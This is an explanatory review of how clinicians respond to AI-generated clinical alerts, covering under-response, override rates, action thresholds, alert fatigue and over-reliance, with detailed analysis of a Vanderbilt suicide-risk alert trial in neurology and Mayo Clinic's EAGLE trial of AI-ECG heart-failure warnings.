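# How clinicians and other reviewers respond to AI alerts that seem less urgent or fall outside their responsibility

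## What counts as under-response to an alert

An AI alert is a message from a statistical or machine-learning model that a case may need somebody's action. Hospitals had computer warnings before they had such models, and much of the research concerns rule-based alerts, which fire whenever a fixed condition is met, such as a dose above a certain limit. A model instead estimates from past cases how likely a problem is, and it can do so for problems that nobody was looking for. For example, a family doctor who orders a routine heart tracing might get back a warning of possible heart failure, and a neurologist seeing a patient about headaches might be warned that the patient may attempt suicide (one trial has put neurologists in roughly this position).

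Under-response means taking no adequate action on an alert that warranted action. It is narrower than an override, which is any decision, stated or silent, not to do what an alert recommends. Clinicians do not act on a large share of alerts, but many overrides are correct because many alerts are wrong.

### From a score to a finished follow-up

A model that reads heart tracings for signs of a weak heart might give a patient a score of 0.12, meaning a 12% chance. The hospital has set its cut-off at 0.10, so the software sends a message to the family doctor who ordered the tracing. She opens it, decides that the patient needs an ultrasound scan of the heart, and orders one. The patient turns up, a cardiologist reads the pictures, and treatment starts if the heart is weak, which is the first point at which the alert helps anyone.

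The process can fail at any step. With a score of 0.09, no message would have gone out, and a case missed that way is a failure of the model or the cut-off, not under-response by a clinician. A message that is sent can still go unread. This happens more easily with a passive alert, which sits in the record or arrives as a message, than with an interruptive alert, which opens on the screen and stays until the clinician answers or dismisses it. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019), 12 hospital clinicians received both kinds in a simulated case, and seven did not notice the passive one until the researchers pointed it out. *An Important and Often Ignored Turnaround Time in Radiology* reports a small count from real practice, in which clinicians read the report for 17 of 29 scans with a finding that obliged the radiologist to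 notify someone.

Clinicians who read an alert may not act on it either. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, computer logs showed what primary-care doctors did immediately after opening 616 passive alerts. They went on to the patient's record in 33.8% of cases overall, 28.1% for alerts that only gave information and 47.1% for alerts that recommended a test. In some of the other cases, the doctor may have acted later or had nothing to do, so not opening the record immediately isn't proof of under-response.

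Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, tracked what doctors in 15 American primary-care clinics did with one alert. The rule-based, interruptive alert concerned patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure and fired 1,243 times in a year. Doctors overrode it in 59.6% of firings and chose "remind me next visit" in another 14.6%. Accepting it only put the suggested orders in a basket, where the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors placed the suggested blood test order in 28.2% of firings and signed about a third of those orders, so roughly 9% of firings led to a signed test order through the alert. They signed no orders for an electronic consultation with a kidney specialist.

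Counting only clicks understates how much doctors responded to the alert. Doctors who saw it signed orders in line with its advice more often than a comparison group for whom it fired silently, without appearing on the screen (49.9% against 34.6%). Some who saw it probably read it, closed it, and then wrote the order in their own way.

### Urgency and remit

An alert's urgency is how quickly harm grows if nobody acts. A reviewer's remit is the range of problems they are trained for, expected to handle and answerable for. Urgency depends on the patient's problem, whoever receives the alert, but the same alert can fall inside one doctor's remit and outside another's.

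The rationale for IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard on medical alarms, grades urgency by how soon a problem is likely to cause harm. Under *Subclause 6.1.2*, an "immediate" problem, such as a stopped heart, is likely to injure or kill within seconds to several minutes, while a "prompt" one, such as high or low blood pressure, takes at least several to many minutes. A third category covers "delayed" harm. Urgency is separate from severity, since a slow disease can also be fatal, so a finding of low urgency can still warrant action. According to *Analysis of critical report notification from musculoskeletal radiology*, the American College of Radiology's guideline on when a radiologist should go beyond the routine written report covers unexpected findings that may need no immediate attention but are likely to harm the patient in time if nobody acts on them.

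All four combinations of urgency and remit occur:

| | Within the recipient's remit | Outside the recipient's remit |
|---|---|---|
| **High urgency** | A cardiac nurse gets an alarm for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and deadly heart rhythm | An orthopaedic surgeon gets a warning that a patient's blood potassium is dangerously high |
| **Low urgency** | A family doctor gets a reminder that a patient's blood pressure has stayed above target | A lung specialist gets a note of calcium in the heart's arteries, on a chest scan done for another reason |

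A researcher who compares only the top left cell with the bottom right will find a difference in response but cannot tell which property caused it. The two properties are also hard for the recipient to separate, because a doctor who does not know a condition well may misjudge how long it can wait.

Clinicians' responsibilities are also less fixed than their job titles suggest. Family doctors routinely treat high blood pressure, yet Samal and colleagues found "Not PCP" (not the primary-care physician) and "labile BP, managed by specialists" among the comments doctors typed when overriding the kidney alert. In Blecker and colleagues' simulated case, which concerned a heart-failure drug, some surgical staff and some clinicians covering for absent colleagues thought the advice was outside their scope. They asked for a way to dismiss the alert for themselves while leaving it in place for others.

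### Two rates that are easy to confuse

The override rate is the share of all alerts that are not acted on, while the under-response rate is the share of warranted alerts that are not acted on. For now, an alert counts as warranted if it is right. Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are right, and clinicians act on 300.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts acted on | 80 | 30 |
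| Wrong alerts acted on | 220 | 270 |
| Right alerts not acted on | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong alerts not acted on | 680 | 630 |
| Override rate | 70% | 70% |
| Under-response rate | 20% | 70% |

The two clinics have the same override rate but provide very different care. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, is 10% in both. In Clinic B it is also 10% among the alerts that clinicians acted on, so they did no better than if they had chosen at random. In Clinic A it is about 27% among the alerts acted on and about 3% among the rest, because the clinicians there had information that the software lacked.

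Most published figures are override rates or similar measures. In a preprint, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) counted 2.85 million alerts during primary-care visits in one New York health system over two separate years, the later ending in June 2022. Clinicians met about 6.5 alerts a visit and acted on 14.65% of them, counting deferrals as inaction. Nobody judged which alerts deserved a response, so the under-response rate is unknown. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

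Calculating the second rate requires a review of patients' records. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) reports such a review for 382 passive drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged both the alert and the doctor's response. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers agreed with 340 of those overrides because the alert did not fit the patient. They judged only 28 alerts to be right. Doctors had heeded 13 of those and wrongly ignored 15, an under-response rate of 54%.

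The 54% is uncertain because it rests on only 28 cases, so three changed verdicts would move it by more than ten points. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about the alerts and less well about the responses. Neither rate describes the whole system, because Park and colleagues picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors frequently overrode. Logs can also exaggerate compliance, whereas clicks understated it in the kidney trial. The computer log showed that doctors had changed or withdrawn 182 of the sampled orders after the alert, but Park and colleagues found that in most of those cases the doctor had prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

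### The threshold for acting

When does an alert warrant action, given that nobody yet knows whether it is right? Pauker and Kassirer brought the standard answer into medicine in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let p be the probability that the alert is right. Four outcomes are possible, each with a value:

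- U1: act, and the alert is right
- U2: act, and the alert is wrong
- U3: do nothing, and the alert is right
- U4: do nothing, and the alert is wrong

Acting is worth p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2 on average, and doing nothing is worth p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4. Write B for U1 − U3, the benefit of acting on a right alert, and C for U4 − U2, the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting is then the better choice when

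p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to **p > C / (B + C)**.

The threshold is 1/20, or 5%, if the benefit is 19 times the cost, and 50% if the two are equal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example from each end of the range: doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Many alerts call for a test rather than a treatment, and C is low when the test is cheap and harmless. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore uses two thresholds: the doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests first in between.

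With a threshold of 5%, the rule complicates the comparison in the table above. In Clinic A, the alerts that clinicians passed over had about a 3% chance of being right. Passing them over was reasonable given what the clinicians could know, even though 20 of the alerts were right, so by that standard Clinic A may have no under-response. In Clinic B, every alert had a 10% chance of being right, which is above the threshold, so all 700 overrides were mistakes, including the 630 that did no harm. Studies do not always make clear whether they report a rate based on outcomes or one based on what was reasonable at the time.

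Whether a condition falls within a clinician's remit can affect C. An unfamiliar action takes a clinician more time and carries more risk of error, so a specialist might reasonably want a higher probability before treating a condition outside the specialty. That argument is harder to apply to a referral, which takes the specialist little effort.

The model assumes that people weigh expected benefits and harms, which they often do not. Djulbegovic and colleagues raise a more technical objection that applies to alerts that predict an event, such as a recurrent blood clot. If the event defines the disease, it is counted twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit of preventing it. For such cases, they propose treating when the untreated risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. If treatment prevents a quarter of events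 and its harm is as bad as a 1% risk of the event, the threshold is 4%.

### Putting an alert off

When an alert is low urgency, the clinician decides when to act rather than whether to act. *When is an Alarm not an Alarm*, an unofficial commentary on a draft amendment to the alarm standard, gives a good working rule: a high-priority alarm interrupts what the caregiver is doing, and a low-priority one calls for planning future work. A doctor who is with a breathless patient is right to leave an alert about another patient's cholesterol until later in the week.

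Postponing an alert makes sense only if someone returns to it. Suppose that acting on an alert is worth 10 units, that a month's delay loses 1 of them, and that acting today would displace other work worth 3. Acting today nets 7 and acting next month nets 9, so waiting is better. But if there is only a 70% chance that anyone returns to the alert, waiting is worth 6.3 on average, and acting today is better. The break-even point in this example is a chance of about 78%. When no person or system is due to return to the alert, postponement becomes an omission, even though nobody decided against acting for the patient.

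Some clinicians interviewed by Blecker and colleagues admitted that they put off passive alerts and then forget them. One remedy is for software to bring the alert back. The kidney alert reappeared at the next visit, though in 18 of the 182 deferred cases the doctor deferred it again, sometimes over several visits. Doctors had to give a reason for overriding the alert but not for deferring it, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some used the defer button as a way out of dealing with it. Repeated alerts also take up time. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, postponing a reminder about smoking saved clinicians no time compared with completing it, partly because the reminder fired again. The other remedy is to make a person responsible for following up. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* describes scheduled follow-up, in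 which a named doctor on a roster has set time to go through outstanding results.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians also become less responsive after repeated exposure to alerts, many of them irrelevant, which is known as alert fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites. The doctors described fatigue at several points. Sometimes they did not register an alert at all. Sometimes they recognised it by its colour or title and closed it unread, which many regarded as efficient rather than as fatigue. At other times they read it, found it laborious to interpret, and over time gave up trying. They complained about alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at once, but rarely about the total number.

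Doctors in these accounts judged alerts by how urgent they seemed and whose responsibility they were. One doctor assumed that an automated message was less urgent than a human one. Another reasoned that no truly important alert would come with a "not now" button. Alerts sent to a whole team got lower priority, since "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". Doctors often did not find an alert tiring if it matched their own responsibilities, even when they frequently disregarded it. One, who was personally legally responsible for discharge medication, was grateful for warnings about it. Junior doctors learned informally what counted as their job, by watching colleagues click alerts away and by waiting for a senior to ask.

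These are recollections from 20 volunteers in urban hospitals, not checked against logs or observation, so they can suggest mechanisms but not how common each one is. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times cannot measure fatigue on their own, because a quick dismissal may reflect either carelessness or practised recognition. As far as they knew, all the participants had seen only rule-based alerts. A more accurate model might cause less fatigue, but it might also lead doctors to accept its alerts as automatically as they now dismiss the old ones.

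### The opposite error

Over-reliance is acting on an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health-care quality research, says clinicians are moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and lists ways this review can fail. Clinicians may rely too heavily on the system, particularly under time pressure (automation bias), or monitor it poorly because it is usually right (automation complacency). Over time, they may also lose the skills needed to catch its mistakes. Human oversight means that a person reviews an AI system's output and can act on it, correct it or reject it, and over-reliance harms this oversight as much as neglect does.

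If unnecessary actions don't count as errors, a clinic can eliminate under-response by acting on every alert. In the earlier example, this would mean acting on all 1,000 alerts, 900 of them unnecessarily. Whether that is worthwhile depends on C. If the benefit is 19 times the cost, acting on every alert yields 1,000 in units of that cost, compared with 1,300 for Clinic A, which chooses alerts well, and 300 for Clinic B, which chooses at random. If the benefit is only four times the cost, acting on every alert loses 500, Clinic B loses 150, and Clinic A gains 100. In Seoul, the reviewers found both errors in the same sample: doctors wrongly ignored 15 correct alerts and wrongly followed 8 incorrect ones.

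## Suicide-risk alerts shown to neurologists

Suicide-risk alerts fall outside most neurologists' responsibilities, and the harm they warn of may be weeks away. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of such alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The trial ran for six months from August 2022 in outpatient clinics for movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and behavioural and cognitive neurology. The researchers chose neurology because some of its patients, such as those with Huntington's disease, are at higher risk of suicide, and because some of the clinics did not routinely screen for it.

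### The model and the two alerts

The model, VSAIL (Vanderbilt Suicide Attempt and Ideation Likelihood), estimates the probability that a patient will attempt suicide within 30 days from the diagnoses, medications, earlier visits and demographic details already in the patient's record. The software ran the model whenever a patient checked in and flagged the visit if the estimate was 2% or higher. It flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, about 8%, involving 561 patients.

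The team had already run the model without showing alerts, to see how well it predicted. *Implementation barriers to suicide prevention-focused clinical decision support* (Walsh, 2023) gives the results for 77,973 patients across the medical centre. In the highest-risk group, about one patient in 23 went on to have suicidal thoughts and about one in 271 (0.37%) attempted suicide. The model's average estimate for flagged patients in the trial was about 3.4%, roughly nine times that 0.37%, so its percentages are too high to take literally.

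Whether such a weak warning justifies a response depends on the response, and this alert recommended only a conversation. With a one in 271 chance of an attempt, the threshold rule favors asking if the benefit of asking a patient who would otherwise attempt suicide is more than 270 times the burden of asking one who would not. A few minutes of questions might meet that standard, but admission to hospital probably would not. Questions also add information that the record lacks. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Suicide prediction method combines AI and face to face screening* (2022), about one in 200 patients in the riskiest tenth attempted suicide within 30 days when researchers ranked patients by either the model or a questionnaire alone. When they combined the two, the rate was about three in 200.

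For about half of the flagged visits, a window appeared when the clinician opened the patient's chart, and the clinician had to answer or dismiss it before continuing. An icon also appeared in the summary panel at the side of the screen and stayed there if the clinician dismissed the window. For the other half, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over it opened the same window.

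trials.co's *Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide (CDS_PS)*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists those choices. The clinician could complete the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, or agree to screen in another way. The clinician could also disagree and say why, report that somebody had already screened the patient, or dismiss the window.

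The software randomized visits, so the same clinician could get a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next. The 71 participants included 24 senior doctors and 32 doctors in training. Five were psychologists, so at least some participants were familiar with suicide risk. Clinicians got an average of only about four pop-ups each over the six months, so the trial provides little evidence about alert fatigue.

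### From a decision to a completed screening

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only | Previous year, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by patients at high predicted risk | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Notes recorded a suicide-risk assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Clinicians decided to screen almost 11 times as often when they got a pop-up as when they got an icon. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but that figure is the odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8), which exaggerates the difference in rates when an outcome is as common as 42%. The interval is wide because only 12 decisions to screen came from the icon group, but even its lower end is a large effect.

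The trial measured decisions to screen by clicks in the alert, so choosing "will screen with alternative method" counted even if the clinician never asked the patient anything. Vanderbilt University Medical Center announced that the pop-ups had led doctors to conduct assessments after 42% of alerts, which is more than the trial established. Two reviewers who read the notes found an assessment for 63 of the 121 decisions in the pop-up group. In the other 58 cases, the clinician may have asked without recording it, or clicked just to close the window. In the icon group, 11 of the 12 decisions led to a recorded assessment, perhaps because only clinicians who already meant to screen opened the alert.

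In the remaining 58% of the pop-up group, some clinicians may have had a good reason not to screen, such as knowing that a colleague had already asked.

The article does not include the number of positive screenings. Clinicians typed 40 comments into the alert, and 32 of them concerned whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. In the 30 days after the flagged visits, the researchers found no recorded suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits for mental illness in either group. The absence of suicidal thoughts is surprising, because at the earlier rate of one in 23, about 26 cases would be expected among 596 visits. Neurology patients may differ from other high-risk patients at the medical centre, or clinicians may have left such thoughts out of the record. It is unknown how many patients in danger the alerts helped to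 find.

The comparison with the previous year suggests that clinicians screened more after the pop-ups arrived, but the figures may not be comparable. At the earlier rate of 8%, clinicians would have recorded an assessment in about 24 of the icon group's 307 visits without any alert, but the article reports only 11. The icon is unlikely to have discouraged clinicians from asking about suicide. All 11 assessments, and all 63 in the pop-up group, came from visits in which the clinician had clicked to screen. The count may therefore have left out assessments made without using the alert, even though the reviewers read the notes for every visit. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that some assessments may have taken place regardless of the alert.

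### What the trial could not measure

The trial had no group without alerts, so it compares two displays but does not measure the effect of having the system. The previous year is a weaker substitute because the clinics also received training, emails, an instructional video and a new form for recording assessments between the two periods. Better record-keeping alone could account for part of the rise from 8% to 22%.

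There was also no psychiatric clinic for comparison. Comparing psychiatrists' response rate to the same pop-ups with the neurologists' 42% would help show how much remit mattered. Even that comparison would need care, because the model's accuracy varies between settings. In Walsh (2023), the model ranked a patient who went on to attempt suicide above one who did not about 84% of the time across the medical centre, but only 63% of the time among psychiatric inpatients. Chance would give 50%, so psychiatrists might reasonably ignore more of its warnings.

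The trial was far too small to measure an effect on suicidal behaviour. If attempts occur after one flagged visit in 271, a trial would need roughly 12,700 flagged visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving. These clinics would take about 21 years to produce that many. The registered plan was also to follow patients for 60 days, but the article reports 30. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness and Implementation of a Clinician Decision Support System* lists a larger trial at Mass General Brigham as still enrolling, with a target of 4,000 emergency patients. But those patients arrive with a psychiatric concern, so a suicide warning is much closer to what their doctors expect to handle.

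### What clinicians say holds them back

The trial's comments give few reasons for not screening. Four comments described the alert as inappropriate for the patient, and two recorded that the clinician had deferred the screening. Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022) asked about obstacles more directly in ten focus groups at Massachusetts General Hospital in early 2020, reported in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*. Of the 40 participants, 24 worked in psychiatry, ten in internal medicine and primary care, five in emergency medicine and one in obstetrics and gynaecology. They discussed a prototype, so their answers reflect expectations rather than experience.

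All ten groups raised liability, and it came up about twice as often as any other concern. Many participants feared being held legally responsible if they sent home a patient the model had marked as high risk and the patient then attempted suicide. A recorded warning could therefore worsen a doctor's legal position even if it added little to what the doctor knew.

Participants in six groups said a thorough assessment was hard to fit into a visit, and participants in four said they were uncomfortable assessing suicide risk or with their current methods. Lack of training explains only part of the difficulty, because participants from psychiatry and emergency medicine described assessment as challenging or frustrating more often than primary-care doctors did.

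Seven groups raised the shortage of mental health treatment, and some participants said the tool would be only as useful as the help available afterwards. Primary-care doctors said they could not reach mental health staff often enough and wanted them on site. They also questioned, more than other participants did, whether it was useful to learn about suicide risk during a visit for something else.

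This last doubt comes closest to the view that suicide risk is somebody else's job. Yet participants in eight groups saw promise for the model in primary care. Participants in seven groups said that every clinician treating a patient should see the result, and participants in four said that some clinicians should not.

In Vanderbilt's own implementation study, which Walsh (2023) summarizes, the team observed clinicians at work in the neurology clinics and tested the alert with them as the trial was starting. Clinicians were again concerned about liability and about what they should document to protect themselves from lawsuits. Their comfort with suicide prevention and with computer alerts in general varied widely. Walsh also mentions unequal access to care, notably in rural areas, but does not say how many clinicians raised each point.

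Mental health staff share these worries, so the worries do not come only from working outside one's specialty. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, interviewed 30 clinicians and ten administrators at three American health systems. The clinicians worked in mental health, and at two of the systems they had used a risk model with patients. They worried about personal liability and scarce resources, and they wanted clear procedures for patients whom they could not reach or who stayed at high risk. One case manager in a behavioural health programme had not always asked patients directly about suicidal thoughts before, and found that most were comfortable with the question.

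The interviewees broadly agreed that experienced clinicians in mental health departments should be the ones to use such models. This is some evidence that people in the specialty see suicide alerts as their work, but it does not show how often clinicians outside it would decline to act.

### How the cut-off and repeat alerts set the workload

The burden on clinicians depends heavily on how high a score triggers an alert and whether the same patient can trigger it again. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) applied a different model, which predicts a suicide attempt within 90 days, to 1.4 million mental health visits over one year at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members. They sent no alerts but calculated how many there would have been across the whole region.

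| Cut-off, as a percentile of risk scores | Alerts on a typical weekday | Counting only each patient's first visit |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 162 | 2 |
| 99th | 14 | 0 |
| 99.5th | 4 | 0 |

Raising the cut-off leaves clinicians fewer alerts to review, but the model then misses more people. At the 95th percentile, it identified only 41.3% of the cases in which a suicide attempt followed, and 6.4% of its alerts, about one in 16, were followed by an attempt.

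The numbers in the last column of the table are low because half of the patients made 11 or more visits in the year, so the same people could trigger an alert many times. A hospital could not safely cut alerts by that much, though, because a patient whose risk rose after the first visit would never trigger one. A system that silenced only repeat alerts within a set period would produce a number of alerts between those in the two columns.

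At HealthPartners, one of the health systems that Yarborough and colleagues studied, case managers received a weekly list of high-risk patients. They worried that patients who stayed on the list would tire of the same questionnaire, so their leaders let them decide whether to repeat it for those who had recently completed one.

Repeat alerts were less of a problem in the Vanderbilt trial, where the 596 flagged visits came from 561 patients. The trial's registration also excluded anyone who had completed the Columbia scale elsewhere in the medical centre within the past week. The three groups of clinics together received roughly five alerts per working day, half of them pop-ups. Clinicians might respond less often in a clinic where patients return every week and each visit triggers another pop-up.

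### Did the neurologists ignore the icon or miss it?

Neurologists decided to screen in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% with the icon. Both alerts carried the same message to the same clinicians, about patients with similar predicted risk. Suicide risk was equally far outside the neurologists' responsibility in both groups, so reluctance to do psychiatry's work cannot by itself explain the difference.

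A simpler explanation is that the clinicians never saw the icon. In Blecker and colleagues' simulation, most clinicians overlooked the passive alert at first, and seeing the pop-up version beforehand did not seem to help. Four of the seven clinicians who began with the pop-up then missed the passive alert, as did three of the five who began with the passive one. These numbers are tiny, but they are relevant to Vanderbilt, where clinicians also encountered both versions.

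Poor visibility could explain the whole drop in screening, from 42% with the pop-up to 4% with the icon, if clinicians missed the icon in about 91% of visits. This assumes that those who noticed it were as likely to screen as those who got the pop-up. Such a high miss rate is possible for a small, rarely seen label on a crowded screen. But if the neurologists noticed the icon as often as the clinicians in Blecker and colleagues' simulation, they would have seen it in about 128 of the 307 visits and acted on it in 12 of those, or 9%. Poor visibility would then explain only part of the drop.

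Neurologists may have responded more to the pop-up than to the icon partly because they see suicide as psychiatry's concern. A neurologist with that view can notice the icon and carry on, but the pop-up requires an answer, and the neurologist may not want a dismissal on record because of liability. If so, the pop-up overcame reluctance as well as inattention. The trial cannot separate the two effects because its pop-up both made the warning visible and required a response. Counting how often clinicians hovered over the icon would help, as would testing a third display that was impossible to overlook but needed no answer.

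Some clinicians may also have seen suicide screening as outside their responsibility, which could help explain why they did not decide to screen in 58% of visits with a pop-up. Their comments give little evidence of this, since "not my job" was not a main theme. But clinicians commented on only 40 of 596 visits, and those who considered the alert irrelevant could dismiss it without commenting.

Other research on displays has had more mixed results than the Vanderbilt study. Walsh and colleagues cite studies in which pop-ups were better at prompting infection precautions and depression questionnaires. They also cite a study of heart-failure medication by Blecker and colleagues, but it tested usability and did not measure whether more patients received the drug. Blecker and colleagues note that the few earlier comparisons of the two displays had not consistently favoured pop-ups. Most of the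 Massachusetts groups that discussed delivery still wanted the software to send them risk information rather than leave them to look for it.

Interruptive alerts can also go unread. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes pop-ups in an intensive care unit that were wrong so often that clinicians overrode some without reading them. One doctor in Blecker and colleagues' study admitted to doing much the same. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* proposes that the degree of interruption should match how critical the problem is. A suicide-risk score is hard to place on that scale because the predicted harm may be 30 days away, but the chance to ask in person ends when the patient leaves. Some of Blecker and colleagues' participants suggested starting with a passive alert and showing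 a pop-up only if nobody had responded after a set time. In a clinic, the pop-up would have to appear before the visit ended.

Running both displays in a psychiatric clinic would test more directly whether clinicians' responsibilities affect how they respond. If psychiatrists also responded to about 4% of the icons, poor visibility would be the likely cause. A much higher rate would suggest that neurologists had seen some of the icons and left them for somebody else. The Vanderbilt registration included plans for a second phase, but only in other specialties outside mental health. *From Publication to Pragmatic Trial* (Walsh, 2025) describes a different study, on preventing blood clots in hospital patients, as the team's second trial.

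## Heart-failure warnings sent to primary care

Heart failure is closer to a family doctor's usual work than suicide risk is to a neurologist's, because family doctors treat many patients who have it and can order the test that confirms it. The EAGLE trial, which Mayo Clinic ran in Minnesota and Wisconsin from August 2019, sent primary-care clinicians warnings about patients with no heart-failure diagnosis who had an ECG for another reason. Most of these warnings could probably wait days or weeks, so the trial gives an idea of how clinicians respond to non-urgent alerts that fall largely within their responsibility.

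### How a model reads a heart tracing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Ejection fraction, a mechanical measure, is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. According to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, an ejection fraction below 50% is low. Some people with a low ejection fraction have no symptoms, and treatment at that stage can delay heart failure.

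Conventional ECG software applies rules that people wrote. For example, it reports a type of heart block if the PR interval, roughly the time a signal takes to pass from the heart's upper chambers to its lower ones, is longer than 200 milliseconds (Sau and Ng, 2023, *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*). No single measurement on the tracing gives the ejection fraction, so developers train a deep-learning model on many past tracings, each labelled with the result of an ultrasound scan of the same heart. Training adjusts the model's internal settings so that its estimates, based on the whole tracing, fit the labels as closely as possible. For a new tracing, the model estimates the probability of a low ejection fraction, and the software flags patients above the cut-off. Sau and Ng report that such models use some features people recognise and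 others nobody had described before.

An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the chamber filling and emptying, is then needed to confirm the result. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* tested one such program on 13,960 patients from four American sites. The program flagged 84.5% of the patients with a low ejection fraction, but only 30.5% of the patients it flagged had one.

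That share falls where the condition is rarer. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* tested Mayo's model on 4,277 adults in two Russian cities. About 26 of them (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or less. At the original cut-off, the model caught about seven of the 26, and only about 6% of the people it flagged had the condition. Its accuracy was 97.0%, lower than the 99.4% that a program flagging nobody would have scored.

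Giving every patient an echocardiogram would avoid these errors but cost much more. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of an echocardiogram at $1,801 and of an ordinary ECG at $50.

### What the alerts changed

The EAGLE researchers randomized 120 primary-care teams, so either everyone in a team received the alerts or no one did. They ran the model on ECGs from 22,641 adults across both groups but showed the results only to clinicians in the alert group. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days. The figures below come from the trial's main report, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), and from Thao and colleagues' later analysis.

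| | Teams with alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 181 | 177 |
| Patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Patients the model flagged | 692 | 664 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| Flagged patients diagnosed with low ejection fraction | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Unflagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 1,879 (17.3%) | 1,764 (17.0%) |
| All patients diagnosed with low ejection fraction | 2.1% | 1.6% |

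Sources differ on how many clinicians were in the group with alerts. Mayo Clinic's press release *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* gives 165, which is 16 fewer than the table, though both give 358 for the whole trial. A later analysis covered only those 165 clinicians. The other 16 may have had no flagged patients to act on.

The alerts led to roughly one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients who had an ECG. The odds ratio was 1.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small. Flagged patients account for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 0.5-point difference between the groups. The rest comes from unflagged patients, for whom no one received an alert, and may be due to chance or differences between the teams.

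Clinicians in the alert group scanned about half of their flagged patients, but they would have scanned many of them without the alert. The usual-care group scanned 38.1% without any warning, presumably because symptoms or the tracing itself had already raised suspicion. If the groups were otherwise alike, the alert led to scans for another 11.5% of flagged patients, or roughly one in five of those who would otherwise have gone without one.

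The alerts raised the share of flagged patients scanned by 11.5 percentage points and the share diagnosed by 5 points. About 43% of the extra scans therefore found a low ejection fraction, close to the 39% for all scans of flagged patients in the alert group. The extra scans were worth doing, since they found disease in patients whom clinicians would otherwise not have scanned.

In the alert group, 349 flagged patients had no scan, and the remaining under-response depends on how many of them needed one. If 39% of them also had a low ejection fraction, clinicians missed about 137 cases, roughly as many as they found. The true number is probably lower, because some clinicians had good reasons to think the warning was wrong. A scan is also less worthwhile for a patient who is dying of another disease, even if the heart is weak.

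The alert made more difference to outpatients than to patients in hospital or an emergency department, who often get an echocardiogram anyway. Thao and colleagues report that clinicians gave echocardiograms to 49.2% of flagged outpatients with the alert and 30.5% without it.

Thao and colleagues found that 95.3% of diagnosed patients received at least one prescription, so few seem to have gone untreated, and patients were mainly lost between the alert and the scan. But the trial tracked diagnoses, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that it was not designed to show whether patients stayed healthier.

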